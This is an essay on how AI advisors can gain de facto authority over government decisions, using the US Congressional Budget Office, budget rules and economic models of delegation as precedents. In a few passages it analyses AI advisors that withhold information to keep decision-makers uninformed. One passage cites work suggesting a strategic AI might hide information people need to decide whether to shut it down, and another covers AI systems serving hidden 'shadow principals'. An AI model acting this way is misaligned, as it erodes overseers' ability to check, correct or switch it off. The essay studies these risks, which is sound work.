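# How AI Advisors Could Acquire De Facto Authority Without Formal Delegation

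## What de facto authority is, and what budget scorekeepers do

An advisor has de facto authority when its advice regularly settles decisions that the law leaves to someone else. This authority can build up without anyone granting it, as officials come to rely on the advisor. That is a concern with artificial intelligence (AI) because governments now use AI systems to forecast, summarise and recommend. The best-documented human precedent is the budget scorekeeper, an official body that estimates how proposals would affect the public budget. Scorekeepers have no power to make policy, yet politicians drop or rewrite proposals because of their estimates.

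In the autumn of 2021 a missing cost estimate held up one of the largest bills before the US Congress, the Build Back Better Act, President Biden's package of social and climate spending. Democratic leaders in the House of Representatives wanted to pass it, but five members of their own party wrote to the Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, on 2 November. Case, Golden and colleagues (2021) told her they could not support advancing the bill until they had seen its score, the published estimate of its cost from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the tax estimators who work with it. House rules did not require a score before the vote, although the Senate's rules for this type of bill did, according to The Hill's *Moderate Democrats press for score before vote on Biden package*. Republicans opposed the bill as a bloc and Pelosi could lose only three Democratic votes, so the five could block it. On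 5 November a slightly different group of five promised to vote for the bill once the CBO had supplied "fiscal information", and no later than the week of 15 November, as The Fiscal Times' *CBO to Congress* (2021) reported.

The CBO released its full score on the evening of 18 November, and the House passed the bill the next morning by 220 votes to 213. Biden had promised a bill that paid for itself, but the CBO estimated that it would add about $160 billion to deficits over ten years, even after counting $207 billion from stricter tax enforcement. The Treasury expected $400 billion from the same enforcement. The holdouts had waited two weeks for the CBO's estimate, but most adopted the Treasury's figure instead and voted yes. The Hill's *House passes giant social policy and climate measure* reports that moderates had known of the discrepancy well beforehand. Jared Golden was the only holdout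 to vote no, and CBS News' *House passes Build Back Better bill after overnight delay* reports that his stated objection was to a tax deduction for the wealthy.

### Authority without the right to decide

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, which the members of the House had throughout. De facto authority, which economists call real authority, is effective control over a decision without the legal right to make it.

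An advisor can exercise such control by gatekeeping, which means deciding in practice which proposals go forward by vetoing some and causing others to be rewritten. It can also do so by agenda-setting, which means influencing which proposals politicians put forward at all, and in what form. Agenda-setting is harder to observe because it leaves no defeated bill. The political scientist Philip Rocco gave an example in The Conversation in November 2021. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Pelosi refused to include provisions that would have tied benefit levels to the length of the crisis, because under the CBO's scoring rules they would have pushed the relief bill above her $3 trillion ceiling.

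Less visible versions of this happen all the time. *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50* (Joyce 2024) describes committees discussing early drafts with the CBO and changing a bill when a preliminary estimate shows it would cost more than they intended or can defend politically. *Broken Budgeting* (Sarin 2026) cites the legal scholars Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman, who noted that congressional drafters "routinely change bill text" because of scores. Whether such a redraft counts as gatekeeping or agenda-setting depends mostly on how far the bill had advanced.

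De facto authority differs from persuasion, in which a person weighs an advisor's reasons and comes to agree. Under de facto authority, the decision follows the advice whether or not the decider agrees, and often without the decider having looked at the reasons. For example, a committee chair may cut a bill because of an estimate the chair thinks is wrong.

Expertise is not enough either, as two kinds of CBO estimate illustrate. A 1981 law told the office to estimate what federal bills would cost state and local governments, alongside its estimates of what they would cost the federal budget. In a profile of itself, the Congressional Budget Office (1990) reported that its federal estimates often affected the final outcome of legislation, because Congress used them to check whether committees had kept within their budget limits. With few exceptions, congressional debates had ignored the state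 and local estimates. The office said this was because they were "only informational" and constrained nobody's budget.

De facto authority also differs from legal delegation. In 1985 Congress set annual deficit targets, with automatic spending cuts if the government missed them. It gave the CBO and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) an equal part in calculating the cuts, and gave the final determination to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the Comptroller General's role intruded on the executive branch's responsibilities. Congress then gave the job to the OMB and left the CBO to write advisory reports. A court could strike down the 1985 arrangement because a statute gave the calculations their force, whereas de facto authority has no such clause for a court to examine.

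An outsider can test for de facto authority by observing whether the decision changes when the advice changes and whether the formal decider seldom departs from the advice. Both conditions are necessary. An advisor who always recommends what the minister already wanted has no control despite a perfect record of agreement, and an advisor who changes one decision but is overruled on the next ten has some influence but no authority. The second condition can be measured as an override rate, the share of recommendations that the person with formal authority rejects or changes. This rate needs careful interpretation because drafters may anticipate the advice. If they adjust their bills before the official estimate appears, little will be left to override, and if they submit only what they expect to pass, the advisor's vetoes will also be rare.

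By this test, the CBO controlled the timing of the House vote on Build Back Better, at least for two weeks, but not the result. A single bill also could not establish de facto authority, because the definition concerns what happens regularly.

### Scores and baselines

A score is the difference between two projections of spending and revenue. The scorekeeper first projects them without the proposal, which gives the baseline, and then works out how the proposal would change them.

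Suppose a tax credit costs $10 billion a year and current law ends it after two years. The ten-year baseline includes $20 billion for the credit. A bill to make it permanent would raise that total to $100 billion, so the bill would be scored as adding $80 billion to the deficit, even though families receiving the credit would notice no change from one year to the next. If scorekeepers had assumed in the baseline that Congress would renew the credit, the same bill would have scored zero. The CBO generally assumes in its baseline that current laws on spending and revenue stay in place, partly because statutes specify how it must build the baseline.

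The score for Build Back Better worked the same way on a larger scale. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Build Back Better Act CBO's Official Score as of Nov. 18* reports that the bill would raise spending by $1.636 trillion and revenue by $1.268 trillion over ten years, increasing the deficit by $367 billion after rounding. The official total left out the $207 billion from tax enforcement because of long-standing guidelines between Congress and the executive.

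The bill also contained a real expiring credit, an increase in the child tax credit that lasted only until the end of 2022. Two Republicans, Senator Lindsey Graham and Representative Jason Smith, asked the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate a modified bill in which this and other temporary policies became permanent. In *Budgetary Effects of Making Specified Policies in the Build Back Better Act Permanent*, the CBO estimated that the modified bill would add $3.0 trillion to deficits, compared with $0.2 trillion for the House's version on the same basis. On 19 December Joe Manchin, a Democrat whose vote the bill needed in an evenly divided Senate, announced his opposition and cited the larger figure, as Good Morning America reported. In *Statement from Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, Psaki (2021) replied that the estimate described something the President had not proposed and the Senate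 would not vote on, but she did not contest the arithmetic. Manchin also cited inflation, so we can't tell how much the $3 trillion mattered to him, but by then his opponents and allies were arguing over an estimate that two critics of the bill had requested.

### Three scorekeepers

Before the CBO existed, Congress depended on executive agencies for cost estimates. Philip Joyce told Waxman (2017), in *This Is Why the Congressional Budget Office Was Created*, that those estimates tended to be low for bills the president liked and high for bills he didn't. Relations broke down under Richard Nixon, who refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated for programmes he opposed. Many in Congress had also stopped trusting his budget office. The Congressional Budget Act, which Nixon signed in July 1974, created the CBO to give Congress its own numbers.

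The two chambers disagreed about what the new office was for. Robert Reischauer, who later ran it, said the House wanted something like a manhole, where Congress would drop a bill in, hear grinding noises, and get back a piece of paper with the cost on it. The Senate also wanted policy analysis, and its candidate, the economist Alice Rivlin, became the first director in February 1975. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director to a renewable four-year term, without regard to party, after the two chambers' budget committees make recommendations.

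The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must publish a baseline and estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. It typically publishes about a thousand cost estimates a year (Congressional Budget Office, 2026). For most tax provisions, the law requires it to use figures from the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. The CBO may not recommend policies. Joyce traces that rule to a meeting Rivlin held in March 1975. Congress made the rule explicit in the office's first appropriation that December, commenting that debate over public policy "must be conducted by elected officials". The CBO describes its estimates as advisory and says the scorekeepers are the budget committees, which enforce the limits. Scholars and journalists usually call the CBO the scorekeeper.

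Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has a narrower brief and, in one respect, a stronger position. The OBR's *Briefing Paper No. 6* explains that until June 2010 the official forecast belonged to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, who could disregard his civil servants' views in making it. The government set up the OBR that year to take over the task, and the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gave it a basis in law. The Chancellor appoints the chair and the two other members of its governing committee, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee can veto any appointment or dismissal. The Treasury Committee approved the current chair, Jonathan Haskel, in July 2026.

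The OBR must produce economic and fiscal forecasts twice in each financial year, looking five years ahead. Once a year it must judge whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, the limits on borrowing or debt that a government sets for itself. It must also report on how accurate its past forecasts were. The Act gives the office complete discretion over its methods but forbids it from considering the effects of any alternative policy, so it cannot cost the opposition's plans. Chote (2024), the office's first full-time chair, adds in *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?* that it may not make recommendations or comment on the merits of individual measures.

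The OBR has a stronger position than the CBO because it produces the government's official forecast. Many countries have an independent fiscal watchdog that publishes figures alongside the government's, but only the OBR, the Dutch CPB and Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau produce the official forecasts, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The CBO's forecasts compete with the OMB's. Parliament has therefore delegated the forecast to the OBR, but ministers and Parliament still decide on taxing and spending. Whatever influence the OBR has over those decisions, which its critics consider excessive, is de facto.

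The CPB (Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis) dates from 1945 and looks the least independent on paper. It sits inside the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and the minister appoints its director in consultation with the rest of the government. The CPB's *How we operate* describes the safeguard, a protocol under which ministers do not instruct the bureau on its research methods or the content of its reports. The bureau produces the official forecasts, analyses current and future government policies, and assesses opposition parties' election programmes. British law bars the OBR from that last task, as the OBR's *Are you allowed to scrutinise and certify opposition party manifesto policies?* explains. The CPB may draw no more than a fifth of its annual budget from outside sources.

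### How the CBO became hard to ignore

None of this guaranteed that anyone would listen to the CBO. Congress cut its budget repeatedly in its first decade, and Reischauer later counted half a dozen "near-death experiences". The office's own accounts show somewhat milder cuts. From 1977 to 1990, Congress gave it less than it requested in every year but one, but its budget fell only once.

Rocco (2021) argues in *Keeping Score* that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) survived because it had political support and because Congress kept investing in fiscal knowledge. The budget committees, created by the same Act, needed the CBO's numbers to hold their own against older and more powerful committees, and they defended it when the Reagan administration attacked it. The usual explanation for the CBO's survival is its reputation for neutral competence, but Rocco objects that Congress cut back other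 analytic bodies with similar reputations. For example, Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on science, in 1995, although that office's appropriation in 1989 was almost as large as the CBO's.

Concern about deficits also gave the CBO much of its influence. During the 1980s Democrats found its projections useful against Reagan's tax cuts, and their 1984 platform mentioned the deficit more than forty times. Rudolph Penner, the Republican economist who succeeded Rivlin, could not take positions on policy but felt it was "safe for me to be against deficits". When Congress adopted rules in the early 1990s requiring new costs to be offset, members began to seek unofficial estimates before committing themselves, and to shelve or rework proposals that would cost too much. According to Rocco, the office's projections were helping to determine what was politically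 possible by the end of the 1990s. Critics who could no longer hope to abolish the CBO tried to change its methods or discredit it.

Rocco also finds that press mentions of the CBO depend largely on the size of the deficit, which suggests that its standing owes a good deal to politicians' current concerns. Similarly, Joyce judges in a later history that the office has had less influence over the budget as a whole in the past fifteen years, as Congress lost interest in reducing deficits, and that its most consistent influence comes from routine estimates of individual bills.

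### What counts as an AI advisor

An AI advisor is an AI system that forecasts, estimates, summarises or recommends for a person who keeps the right to decide. Examples include a model that drafts cost estimates for a committee's staff and one that condenses ten thousand consultation responses into two pages for a minister. The second model recommends nothing, but the minister will probably never see what it leaves out. An AI advisor can also advise someone other than the final decision-maker. If a scorekeeper used a model to prepare its scores, the model would advise the scorekeeper, which would advise the legislature, and an analyst would have to test for de facto authority at each step.

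Legislators delegate formal authority when a statute lets a program issue a tax assessment or refuse a permit in its own right. Such a program is not an advisor, and the argument about it is over the terms of the delegation. Systems whose output takes effect unless an official steps in are harder to classify. They count as advisors because the official still holds the right to decide, but a low override rate may mean only that officials didn't review the output.

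## Why decision-makers follow advice they are free to reject

Checking advice takes time and effort, so people with the right to decide often accept it unchecked. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this mathematically and explains how an advisor's de facto authority can grow while the law stays the same, and why the person losing control may welcome the change.

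### A model of formal and real authority

A principal has the formal authority to choose one of several proposals, or none, and an advisor investigates them for her. At first neither can tell the proposals apart, and some are so harmful that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal can also investigate. With probability E she learns what every proposal is worth, and otherwise she learns nothing. The advisor learns their worth with probability e. Each chooses how hard to investigate, and each further increase in the probability of learning their worth takes more effort than the last.

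If the principal learns the facts, she picks her favourite proposal, whatever the advisor recommends. If only the advisor learns them, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither does, no proposal is adopted. The advisor's de facto authority is therefore the probability that he determines the choice, (1 − E)e, where E is the principal's probability of learning the facts and e is the advisor's.

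The principal accepts the advisor's recommendation because they share some interests. Their congruence, written α, is the share of her best possible payoff that she can expect from the advisor's choice. At α = 0.8, accepting an unchecked recommendation gets her 80% of that payoff on average, while rejecting it gets her nothing. This assumes that the advisor's preferred option never leaves her worse off than inaction. If it could, Aghion and Tirole note, she might refuse to approve anything until he produced evidence ruling out the harmful proposals. That would give her some power even when uninformed, provided she could verify the evidence.

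The principal's effort and the advisor's effort depend on each other. Suppose the principal's best payoff is 1, e is the probability that the advisor is informed, and α measures how closely their interests align. If she stays uninformed, she gets αe on average, so learning the facts gains her 1 − αe. She therefore checks less when the advisor is better informed or shares more of her interests. The advisor benefits from his research only when she is uninformed, so he works less hard when she checks more. Auditing for embezzlement is different because everyone knows in advance which action is wrong, and more checking improves behaviour.

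### A worked example

Suppose each side's best payoff is 1, and each gets 0.8 from the other's favourite. Investigating costs the principal E² and the advisor ce²/2, where c sets how expensive the advisor's research is. Both investigate until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

2E = 1 − 0.8e

ce = 1 − E

The table gives their solutions for an expensive advisor (c = 2) and for one whose costs have halved (c = 1), perhaps because computing has become cheaper.

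| | c = 2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal learns the facts (E) | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| Advisor learns the facts (e) | 0.3125 | 0.833 |
| Principal decides | 37.5% of cases | 16.7% |
| Advisor decides | 19.5% | 69.4% |
| Nothing happens | 43.0% | 13.9% |
| Principal's net payoff | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The advisor goes from deciding about 20% of cases to about 69% without any change in the law. The principal voluntarily gives up control by checking less than half as often as before, yet her payoff after costs, E + 0.8(1 − E)e − E², rises from 0.39 to 0.69. Without any advisor it would be 0.25.

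The override rate would barely reflect this. Suppose a congruence of 0.8 means that she and the advisor prefer the same option in four cases out of five, and that in the fifth the advisor's choice is worthless to her. She then overrules 7.5% of the expensive advisor's recommendations and 3.3% of the cheaper one's. Both rates are low, although the cheaper advisor decides three and a half times as many cases. Since advisors may withhold proposals they expect her to refuse, Aghion and Tirole suggest also looking at who benefits from the decisions and whose favour people in the organisation seek.

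The principal's effort depends on how often the advisor knows the facts, whatever the reason, so all of this can happen even if the advisor has no ambitions. If a developer built a system that knew the facts 83% of the time, the principal would still check one case in six.

An advisor can also gain authority without improving if the principal is overloaded. If she had two such matters to handle instead of one, and the strain on her depended on the total attention she gave them, the expensive advisor would decide 35% of cases in each instead of 20%. Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that when delay is harmful, the principal makes only a cursory check, or none if she trusts the advisor enough.

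### When the principal trusts too much

How much the principal checks the advice depends on how closely she believes the advisor's interests match her own, and she may be wrong. Stocker and Lehr (2025) point out in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that AI systems may also serve developers, platform providers or advertisers, whom they call "shadow principals".

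If she acts on a congruence of 0.8 when the true value, α, is lower, her payoff is 0.234 + 0.195α with the expensive advisor and 0.139 + 0.694α with the cheaper one. The two payoffs are equal when α is about 0.19. Below that, the cheaper advisor leaves her worse off than the expensive one, and below 0.16 it leaves her worse off than having no advisor.

These thresholds are low partly because the model assumes that unchecked recommendations never do active harm. Suppose instead that an advisor served the decision-maker perfectly in four cases out of five and did damage in the fifth. Its average congruence would fall below 0.19 if that damage were slightly more than three times as large as the benefit from a success. If such failures were rare enough, checking one case in six might not reveal them for a long time.

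The advisor may also have reasons to keep the principal uninformed. In the model, he wants to help her check only if he gains more from her becoming informed than from getting his own way. In the example, this requires e to be below 0.8. The expensive advisor, whose e is 0.31, would share what he knows to help her check, while the cheaper one, whose e is 0.83, would rather not. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an early application of these ideas to AI, similarly suggests that an AI system acting strategically might have reasons to withhold the information people need to decide whether to switch it off.

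### How much a biased advisor can convey

The principal often can't verify what the advisor tells her. Economists call such advice cheap talk, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty or reward for the sender and that nobody can check. In the standard model, published by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, a biased advisor can still be informative, but only in coarse terms.

Suppose a programme could cost anything from nothing to £10 billion, with every figure equally likely. The advisor knows the true cost and always wants the minister to set aside £1 billion more than that. The minister knows this, so the advisor can't credibly give her an exact figure. If she believed him, he would add £1 billion, and if she subtracted £1 billion, he would add £2 billion. But he can credibly tell her whether the cost is above or below £3 billion. She then sets aside the middle of the range, which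 is £6.5 billion if the cost is above £3 billion and £1.5 billion if it is below. If the cost were exactly £3 billion, the advisor would want £4 billion, which is equally far from both amounts. He therefore prefers the larger amount when the cost is above £3 billion and the smaller one when it is below, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted at least £2.5 billion more than the true cost, she couldn't believe anything he told her about it.

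If the harm from an error grows with its square, the minister's typical error is £2.9 billion with no advice and about £1.8 billion with the coarse advice. Letting the advisor set the figure would be better than either, since the error would always be exactly £1 billion. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal prefers handing over the decision to asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the example, delegation remains the better choice until the bias reaches about £2.9 billion. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. However, *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that a minister can sometimes do better than by delegating if she keeps the decision and hears a junior official's advice through a senior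 official with the opposite bias.

Cheap talk therefore gives a second reason to follow advice. A minister who second-guesses the advisor's figures gets vaguer information, so she can do better by habitually accepting them unaltered. Even a naive minister who took the inflated figure at face value would be only £1 billion out, closer on average than a sceptical one. Her error would grow with the advisor's bias, however. Advisors also can't always tell how sceptical their listener is, and *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) includes this uncertainty in a model of financial advisers and their clients.

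When a decision is yes or no, asking for advice can have the same result as handing over the decision. If a minister acts on the advice at all, her advisor will give whichever advice leads her to the answer he prefers. She will follow it as long as doing so is better for her, on average, than ignoring it.

### When the advisor is an AI

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks when an AI system that guides a firm's strategy would need formal authority. In his model, managers follow the system's recommendations with some probability and otherwise use their own judgement. The more often they follow them, the less the firm gains by giving the system formal control. If managers always follow them and are as confident as the system, the firm gains nothing from formal control. In a later version of the abstract, Gans writes that "credibility substitutes for control" and argues that transparent systems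 can guide people through influence, while opaque ones need formal control.

He assumes, for illustration, that managers accept 85% of an AI system's recommendations about supply chains, where data are plentiful, but 40% of those about entering new markets. Formal control over the decision is then worth more than twice as much for new markets. If he is right, organisations will have the least reason to grant AI formal authority in the areas where it already has the most de facto authority, so someone looking only for formal delegations would miss that de facto authority.

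Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and admits that its contrast between data-driven machines and intuitive humans extrapolates from stereotypes. The paper also takes the rate at which managers follow advice as given, so it can't distinguish managers who have checked the advice from those who have stopped checking. In a 2026 magazine version, Gans suggests that organisations can reduce oversight as an AI builds a record of good performance, which the principal in the Aghion–Tirole model would do without being told.

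Less checking can be harmful even if the advice is unbiased. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives AI advice and then chooses how much more to find out before acting. The advice can lower the average quality of the final decision when there are three possible states of the world, but not when there are only two. In their example, a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a mild condition, a severe one, or one that treatment would make worse. The advice can seem decisive enough that the doctor skips further tests, even though the tests would have led to better decisions on average. Where such harm is possible, making the AI more informative can worsen decisions at first, before further improvements make them better. The paper's measure of decision quality excludes the effort the doctor saves, so the doctor could be content with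 an arrangement that is worse for patients.

The same conflict can arise between an institution and its staff. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. In its numerical illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. A worker who can't spot the AI's errors then prefers to hand the task over whenever doing it would take effort worth more than 1.4, which leaves the institution worse off. In the model, a small difference in someone's ability to check can also switch them from doing all the work to handing all of it over. A minister could therefore lose control to an AI system that only her staff use.

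Both results hold even if workers are diligent and rational. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a possible response from earlier work by Susan Athey and colleagues, which found that an organisation might invest less in an AI's reliability so that its staff keep gathering information. This has a serious drawback, because the organisation gives up better advice.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) examines how AI systems come between decision-makers and the underlying record, using imperial China as the precedent. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep power for himself, and was left with more paperwork than one person could handle. A secretariat began attaching draft replies to incoming documents. The emperor could approve a draft with a stroke of his red brush, but to reject it he had to work out a reply himself. Under the earlier Tang dynasty,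 court eunuchs gained power by controlling which reports reached the throne first. Niu compares the secretariat to language models that draft memos, and the eunuchs to search systems that select which documents an official sees. In terms of the Aghion–Tirole model, both make advice easy to accept but leave independent investigation as hard as before.

### Rules, blame and hidden errors

The models don't fully explain the influence of budget scorekeepers, because procedural rules can give advice force even when the decision-maker is well informed. In the Aghion–Tirole model, an informed principal always chooses what she prefers, so the model can't explain why a committee chair would cut a bill because of an estimate the chair distrusts. It also leaves out the budget limits that made Congress heed the CBO's estimates of federal costs but not of state and local costs.

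Authority that depends on the principal's ignorance should weaken as the stakes rise, because she has more reason to investigate. In the worked example, when her potential gain doubles, she checks everything and the advisor's share of decisions falls to zero. Yet House moderates waited for the CBO's score even on a bill as large as Build Back Better. An AI advisor that gained influence only by saving people effort might lose it on the issues they care about most, unless a rule or convention also tied them to its numbers.

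Fear of blame could have a similar effect to a rule. Niu argues that an official who wrongly overrides an AI system bears full responsibility, while one who follows its mistaken advice can point to the system's reliability. If the expected blame outweighs what the official would gain by overruling the system, she will follow its advice even when she knows better. She then has less reason to learn the facts, and the outcome is the same as if she had formally delegated the decision. In the worked example, the cheaper advisor would go from deciding 69% of cases to deciding all of them.

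The models also make errors too easy to see. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an advisor who knows nothing admits it, and a principal who investigates learns the whole truth. A language model can produce a fluent answer whether or not it is correct. Niu cites tests from 2024 in which leading legal research tools gave false information in roughly 17% to 33% of cases, although their vendors claimed to have solved the problem. If nobody notices the errors, the principal can't distinguish the advisor from one that makes none, so she can't learn that her trust is misplaced.

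Niu looked for signs of this in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. As a country's government put more of its services online, a public database became less likely to record any AI failure there in a given year. The evidence is thin, because there are only 80 observations and the main estimate falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The database also covers AI failures in general, and online services are a poor proxy for AI advice. Niu acknowledges that the countries with fewer recorded failures may simply be safer.

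Budget estimates have this problem even without AI. When Congress drops a bill because of its estimated cost, the bill never takes effect, so nobody can check the estimate against the actual cost.

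## How a cost estimate blocks or reshapes a bill in the US Congress

The Congressional Budget Office's estimates are only advisory, but under rules Congress has adopted, a bill whose estimated cost exceeds a limit may need extra votes. An estimate can therefore stop a bill that most members want to pass, so drafters often adjust a bill until its estimate is acceptable.

### From first draft to waiver vote

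While a committee is drafting a bill, its staff ask analysts at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) what different versions would cost. CBO answers thousands of requests for help each year, some by phone or email, and may keep its advice on drafts confidential. By comparison, it published 779 formal estimates in 2025 (CBO 2026). If staff drop a provision after a phone call with an analyst, there may be no public record that the provision existed.

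The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) issues its formal estimate after a full committee approves the bill. Analysts work from the text as written, regardless of what its sponsors intend or how likely Congress is to amend it later. According to CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates*, estimates usually cover five years for programmes that Congress funds annually. They cover ten years for taxes and for mandatory spending, which continues under standing law without an annual vote.

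Analysts often have a range of plausible costs in mind, but enforcing a budget limit requires a single figure for each year. They therefore give the middle of the range, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Further Improving CBO's Cost Estimate Reports*. For example, the estimate of $109 billion over ten years for President Biden's universal preschool plan depended, as Sarin points out, on assumptions about which states would join and how many parents would enrol their children.

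Congress then compares the estimate with its budget resolution, a plan that sets total spending and revenue and divides the spending among committees. Suppose a committee may add $40 billion of spending under the resolution and approves a bill that the CBO expects to cost $46 billion. Any senator can raise a point of order, an objection that a bill breaks a rule. If the presiding officer upholds it, the bill goes back to the committee, which can cut $6 billion from it. Supporters can also ask the Senate to waive the rule, which takes 60 of its 100 votes. If the CBO had estimated the same text at $39 billion, the objection would have failed.

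*Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2024) notes that a member has to raise a point of order before anyone can rule on it, and that the law tells the chambers to use figures from their own budget committees when applying budget rules. The committees normally rely on the CBO, but they can use other figures, as Senate Republicans did when they picked their own baseline for the 2025 tax law.

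The House can also waive budget rules more easily than the Senate can. It usually waives points of order in the resolution that sets the terms for debating a bill, and a simple majority can pass that resolution. A high score therefore blocks a bill in the House mainly when some of the majority's own members object, as with Build Back Better. In the Senate, most waivers take 60 votes. Ending debate on an ordinary bill also takes 60, so the waiver requirement matters most when some senators would vote to end debate but not to waive the budget rules.

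The table shows several of the Senate's rules, as described in the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order*.

| Rule | What the Senate checks | The bill breaks the rule if | Votes to waive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee allocation | Spending in the bill | It exceeds the committee's share | 60 |
| Budget totals | Overall spending and revenue | Spending rises above the agreed total, or revenue falls below it | 60 |
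| Pay-as-you-go | Deficit over roughly five and ten years | The bill adds to the deficit over either period | 60 |
| Short-term deficits | Deficit in each of the next ten years | It adds more than $10 billion in any year without offsetting this over the decade | 60 |
| Long-term deficits | Deficit in each of the four decades after that | It adds more than $5 billion in any of them | 60 |
| Mandate estimate | CBO estimate of costs imposed on states, local governments and businesses | No such estimate is in print | 50 |

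In 1990, the CBO said Congress was ignoring estimates of what bills would cost state and local governments. Congress has since required a published estimate of these costs for bills that committees approve, and a second rule bars bills that impose unfunded costs on those governments above a set limit. But a simple majority can waive either rule, so these estimates still have less force than estimates of federal costs.

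### Automatic cuts and *Bowsher v. Synar*

The Gramm–Rudman Act of 1985 gave budget estimates direct legal force. It set annual deficit targets that fell to zero by 1991, and required automatic cuts if the average of the CBO's and the OMB's deficit projections exceeded the target. The Comptroller General reviewed the two offices' figures and reported the necessary cuts to the president, who had to order them without changes.

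Mike Synar, a Democratic congressman who had voted against the Act, challenged it in court. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two against the Comptroller General's role. To calculate the cuts, the Comptroller General had to interpret the law and decide how to apply it, which the Court considered executive work. The majority reasoned that he was answerable to Congress because Congress could remove him from office. Letting him carry out the law would therefore give Congress control over its execution, which the Constitution assigns to the executive branch.

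The Court did not object to the use of a forecast to trigger automatic cuts. A lower court had rejected the argument that Congress had given away too much of its power, and the Supreme Court did not rule on that question. In 1987 Congress restored the automatic cuts by giving the final calculation to the OMB, which works for the president. The original Act had also provided that if the courts struck down the trigger, the cuts would take effect only when Congress passed them and the president signed them, making the official report only advisory.

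Even when the estimates had legal force, they did little to control deficits. Sarin reports that only one significant round of cuts took place. In other years politicians used accounting tricks to avoid the cuts, or cancelled or overrode them. A slightly more optimistic growth forecast could raise projected revenue enough to make cuts less likely, so officials had a reason to skew the forecast. After the recession of 1990, the Act would have required cuts of 50%, with many programmes exempt, but Congress changed the rules instead.

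### Pay-as-you-go

The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 capped the spending that Congress approves each year and introduced a pay-as-you-go rule for taxes and most mandatory spending. Under this rule, new laws could not add to projected deficits over five years. If Congress cut a tax, it had to offset the cut by raising another tax or reducing spending. A recession could still increase the deficit, but it would no longer trigger cuts because the rule counted only the effects of new laws.

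Pay-as-you-go made each bill's score more important because the crucial figure was now the change in the deficit caused by legislation, rather than the total deficit, as it had been under Gramm–Rudman. A bill estimated to spend $60 billion over the period and raise $55 billion in new taxes would need another $5 billion in savings, unless analysts could be persuaded that the taxes would raise $60 billion. Paul Ginsburg, a former CBO economist, said in 1991 that the numbers were "more important than they ever were".

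The five-year limit also gave Congress a reason to delay costs. Robert Reischauer, then the CBO's director, told Congress in 1993 that it was becoming easier to push the cost of tax cuts and new benefits past 1995, when the period ended. As the budget moved into surplus later in the decade, Congress lost interest in the rule. It passed large tax cuts in 2001 without paying for them, and the rule expired in 2002.

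Congress revived pay-as-you-go in a 2010 statute, but the CBO has little formal part in it. The CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) explains that the OMB keeps running totals of new laws' effects on the deficit over five and ten years. If either total shows an increase at the end of a congressional session, the OMB must order cuts. The OMB generally uses its own estimates. Congress could tell it to use estimates from the CBO and the congressional tax estimators instead, but has rarely done so.

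Congress often avoids these cuts by exempting a bill or clearing the totals, and it waived the rules for the 2017 tax law. Republican congressman Andrew Clyde compared this to running up a trillion-dollar credit card bill each year and shredding the statement.

The CBO's influence continued to grow even as the legal limits weakened. The Senate has its own pay-as-you-go rule, but Sarin attributes much of the CBO's influence to habit. After years of judging bills by their effect on the deficit, members kept asking for scores and often refused to vote without them, as the House moderates did in 2021. Joyce finds, however, that the CBO has recently had less influence over the budget as a whole, which suggests that members may insist on seeing a score without doing much to reduce total borrowing.

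### The Byrd Rule

Estimates have more formal consequences in reconciliation, a procedure for passing bills that carry out the budget resolution. The Senate limits debate on these bills to 20 hours, so supporters can pass them by a simple majority without first finding 60 votes to end debate. That makes reconciliation attractive for policies that have little to do with the budget. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd complained that one reconciliation bill contained 122 unrelated items, and the Senate voted 96 to 0 to adopt his proposal to restrict such items.

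Under the Byrd Rule, a senator can object to an individual provision, and if the objection succeeds the Senate removes that provision and keeps the rest of the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) lists six grounds for objection. Three depend on budget figures:

- The provision doesn't change spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
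- It increases spending or reduces revenue when its committee has missed the savings target, or other budget target, that Congress set for it.
- It increases the deficit in a year after the period that the bill covers, and the committee's part of the bill does so as a whole.

The last test explains why many tax cuts have an expiry date. Suppose a bill covering ten years includes a tax cut worth $30 billion a year. If the cut is permanent and nothing offsets it, it adds $30 billion to the deficit in the eleventh year and fails the test. If it expires after the tenth year, it passes, although its ten-year score is the same. The 2017 tax law used expiry dates to hold down its cost.

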